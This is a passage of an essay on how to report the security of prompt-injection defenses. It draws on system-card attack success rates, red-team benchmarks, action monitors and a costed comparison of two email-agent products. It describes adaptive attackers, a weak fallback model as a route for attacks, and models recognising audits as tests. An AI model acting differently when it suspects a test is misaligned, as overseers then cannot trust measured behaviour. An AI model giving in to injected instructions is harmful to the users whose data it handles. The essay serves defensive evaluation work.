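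For attacks that need human ingenuity, hours of expert testing are a suitable unit, and the rule of three works for them too. Anthropic's paid testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version of its newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the 95% upper limit is 3 in 1,736 hours, or one in about 580 hours. The result is therefore compatible with one full-time tester finding a universal jailbreak every 14 or 15 weeks on average. But the rate may not be constant, because testers learn, and an hour of testing by an expert is more informative than an hour by a beginner.

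Bounties and competitions also put a price on attacks. If somebody claims a $15,000 reward, at least one capable person was willing to do the work for that much or less. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because the attack may be too difficult or the people who could manage it may have chosen to do other work. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. These totals don't measure how much effort the first success took, which a buyer would want to know.

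A defense can take great effort to break and still not be secure in the cryptographer's sense. Nasr and colleagues point out that breaking a good cipher takes more computation than current technology can deliver, while a defense that a cluster of chips can break in 24 hours is only expensive to break. Such a defense may be enough to protect a small firm's bank statements, but probably not secrets that a government wants.

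### What tests can't show, and what proofs add

One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks shows that it is secure. Edsger Dijkstra said much the same about testing for bugs. *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016) concludes that a newly discovered attack can justify adding a guard, but no observation can justify removing one. To refute the claim that no system is secure without a certain guard, someone would have to find a system that is secure without it, and no observation can establish that a system is secure.

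This may be part of the reason pattern counts and guard counts keep growing. Herley's argument applies to claims about security in general, however, and a developer can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. For example, a test could disprove the claim that a guard keeps the success rate of a specific set of attackers below 1%, or the claim that the rate would exceed 1% without the guard. The developer only has to run the same attackers against the system with and without the guard.

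Proofs can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only if somebody can define precisely what must not happen. Rando and colleagues argue that this definition is the main obstacle for language models, since nobody has formally defined a "harmful" answer or a useful limit on what an attacker may type. They suggest working on smaller problems that can be defined exactly.

Bounding defenses provide some properties that are precise enough to prove. "The agent never sends mail to an address outside this list" is one, because it concerns ordinary software, not the model's judgment. If a proof establishes it, the chance p of a successful attack is zero for that harm, however many attempts are made, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. They can fail. Böhme mentions a thief who stole $31 million in cryptocurrency in 2017 by exploiting a flaw in the code that implemented a protocol. Experts had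 formally verified the protocol, but their proof did not cover the code.

A test of a bounded system can therefore concentrate on its rules and code. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared prompts and detectors with monitors that check each action, in a simulation with 13 tasks. An adaptive attacker with 25 attempts beat every combination of prompts and detectors. The strictest monitor let attacks through on 8% of the tasks, and on 23% when the attacker fully controlled the model. Neither attacker carried out any of the most harmful actions.

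These percentages correspond to one and three of the 13 tasks. This looks much like the case where attacks always succeed on a few tasks and never on the rest, so more attempts would probably add little. The remaining attacks used permitted actions, such as writing a false report.

The result for prompts and detectors is less reliable, because the simulation assumed that both weaken with every attempt. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran real models, that assumption did not hold for the larger one. The result for monitors depends less on the model's behavior, but it does depend on how well the monitors are written. Of 33 working attack variants, a carelessly written monitor would have let through 18, a more careful version 6, and the strictest version 1.

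## What should a security claim report instead of counts?

Developers of leading models publish system cards with their new models, and these already include much of what a buyer would need to estimate the risk of prompt injection. The better cards give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts and different kinds of work, with safeguards on and off. Makers of scanners could report the same rates for their products.

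### What system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, is especially detailed. Anthropic upgraded the model in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures below describe the earlier version. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios, then made 200 attempts at each. In the browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts per scenario, using attacks developed against an older model.

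The safeguards were mainly probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 31/40 | 2.05% | 18/40 |
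| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38/40 | 12.80% | 36/40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2/14 | 0.07% | 2/14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10/110 | 0% | 0/110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, down from 38. The probes would therefore help a lot against someone who tries once but very little against someone who tries 200 times. A report that gave only one of these measures would mislead some buyers.

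The choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on and the probes off, the older coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target system, and they risk detection if they keep trying.

No attack succeeded in the browser test's 110 scenarios, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. That limit applies only to similar attacks prepared against an older model.

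The coding results also show why testers should attack the whole product. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for hacking requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests. Every successful attack came through it, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The requests passed to Opus 4.8 may have been more dangerous, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them all. Still, a safeguard against one risk seems to have increased another, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed this.

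Gray Swan created a separate benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) and several model developers. It contains 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they worked on many models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

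The coding figure illustrates how little a fixed collection of attacks can predict. After 15 attempts, 0.3% of these attacks had succeeded, while the stronger adaptive attacker succeeded in 57% of single attempts against the same model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections from an automated attacker, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But these are averages per query, so they don't show how much an attacker gains by trying again. OpenAI does report this for jailbreaks, counting the model as successful at n attempts only if it resists all n. It also gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks. The jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production, so they don't measure the remaining risk in the deployed product.

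An average can also hide a higher failure rate on the attack route that matters most to a buyer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that an earlier OpenAI model rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how attacks would reach the small firm's email agent.

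The main contribution of *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) is a method for keeping results up to date, in which Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

### A minimum report

To cover the four parts of residual risk, and what the defense costs in lost work, a report needs at least six entries:

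1. The attacker the maker assumed, including the number of attempts, what the attacker knows about the defense, and what feedback the attacker gets.
2. The success rate by number of attempts, with an interval.
3. The result for the assembled system, with its version and the date of the test.
4. The worst effect that a successful attack can still have.
5. The false positive rate on real traffic.
6. The utility that remains with the defense on.

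A security claim should report the attack success rate for more than one number of attempts, because the rate can rise steeply as attempts increase. According to VentureBeat, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test without safeguards was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% for 200 attempts.

The model and its safeguards need to be tested together because safeguards vary widely in effectiveness. When Anthropic tested browser agents with an adaptive attacker, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A buyer who knew only that the product had safeguards could not have known which of the last two rates applied.

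A vendor often can't name the worst effect of an attack, because it depends on which tools the customer connects. But the vendor can still state what an attack could do with a given tool, for example that an agent with a send tool may send anything it can read to anyone.

Even good system cards omit items on this list. The prompt injection section of Anthropic's September card covers the attacker, the attempts and the effect of the safeguards, but it doesn't report the probes' false positive rate or the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

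### Two products compared

Suppose the small firm must choose between two products for its email agent. The figures in this comparison are invented. Product A has 800 patterns and six guards, and lets the agent search old mail and reply to anyone. Product B has no patterns and lets the agent only read new mail, write a report to one folder, and save draft replies for an employee to send.

Testers run 40 independent campaigns against each complete product. In each campaign, an attacker sends up to 50 emails and rewrites the message after every failure.

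| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeed with the first email | 1 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Campaigns that succeed within 50 emails | 12 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Success rate within 50 emails, with 95% interval | 30% (17% to 47%) | 80% (64% to 91%) |
| Worst effect | A stranger receives the bank statements | A false report leads the owner to pay the wrong person |
| Average harm of a successful campaign | $20,000 | $1,500 |
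| Harmless emails blocked in a year | 60 of 12,000 | 0 of 12,000 |
| Tasks completed in a year | 3,800 of 4,000 | 3,200 of 4,000 |

Suppose the firm expects one such campaign a year, each blocked email costs $25, and an employee can finish each remaining task for $5. The yearly costs are then:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from attacks | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| Blocked emails | $1,500 | $0 |
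| Unfinished tasks | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $8,500 | $5,200 |

B is cheaper by $3,300 a year, even though attacks on it succeed far more often. Any one of these facts would reverse the choice:

- A leak of bank statements costs less than $9,000 on average.
- Attackers mount such a campaign less than about once every three years.
- Each unfinished task costs more than $10.50, perhaps because customers leave when they have to wait.
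- Copied attacks, which the comparison leaves out, cost the firm over $3,300 a year more with B than with A. A cheap scanner in front of B might then be enough to restore its lead.
- One of B's permissions turns out to let the agent run any command. A successful campaign could then leak the bank statements too, and B's expected loss from attacks would rise to $16,000.

The firm would also choose A if fewer than 13.5% of campaigns against it succeeded. The interval of 17% to 47% makes this unlikely. If A's maker had run only ten campaigns and three had succeeded, the success rate would still be 30%, but the interval would be 7% to 65%. The firm could then be much less sure that B was the better choice.

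These calculations don't use the numbers of patterns, guards or permissions. If A's maker doubled its patterns to 1,600, the firm would have no reason to change any figure in the table until someone repeated the tests.

### Objections to this kind of reporting

Testing like this is expensive. Forty campaigns by skilled attackers are probably beyond the means of most open-source projects, and even an automated attacker needs a realistic copy of the customer's system. Makers can reduce the cost by sharing benchmarks and attackers, as several large developers do with Gray Swan's. A small maker can also run ten campaigns and publish the wide interval. Makers can work out the worst permitted effect without running any attacks, using only a list of what the agent can do. Some of the most useful results are also cheap, such as the zeros Agent Threat Rules publishes for itself on public test collections.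 A customer with a lot to lose may still have to pay for further tests.

The results also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks. Anthropic had also started to include answers from fallback models, so the additions may not explain the whole increase. Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them.

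This is a good reason to date each result and repeat the tests, as Google DeepMind does with Gemini. When a maker introduces a stronger attacker, it should also rerun the old one, as Anthropic did for coding. Otherwise, customers can't tell whether the product got worse or the test got harder. Pattern counts also go out of date, but this is harder to notice because the count stays the same when attackers find a way around the patterns.

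Some makers may worry, with some reason, that detailed reports help attackers. An attacker who reads the September card learns that coding agents are a more promising target than computer-use agents, and that the fallback model is the weak point. But customers need the same information to decide which tools to allow. A maker can publish success rates without the text of the attacks, and withhold details of a weakness until after fixing it. Attackers can also find many weaknesses by trying the product themselves, which most customers don't have the time or skill to do.

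The most serious objection is probably that makers will game the tests. A maker could train its product on a well-known benchmark, choose a weak attacker, or decide what counts as a good result after seeing the numbers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biological risk tests when he asks what score would have triggered the next safety threshold.

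Developers can limit this by setting the threshold in advance and using attackers that played no part in training. OpenAI took half of its fixed jailbreaks from such an attacker and used only such attackers to test longer conversations. Outside testers are even better, but comparisons between models can still be skewed. Anthropic explains that models used in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because people tailored many of the attacks to them, so it leaves those models out of its comparison.

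A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits looked for misaligned behaviour in general, so they don't show whether models resist prompt injections better in tests than in ordinary use. If they do, published attack success rates are too low. A limit on tool calls avoids this problem because the software that enforces it works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.
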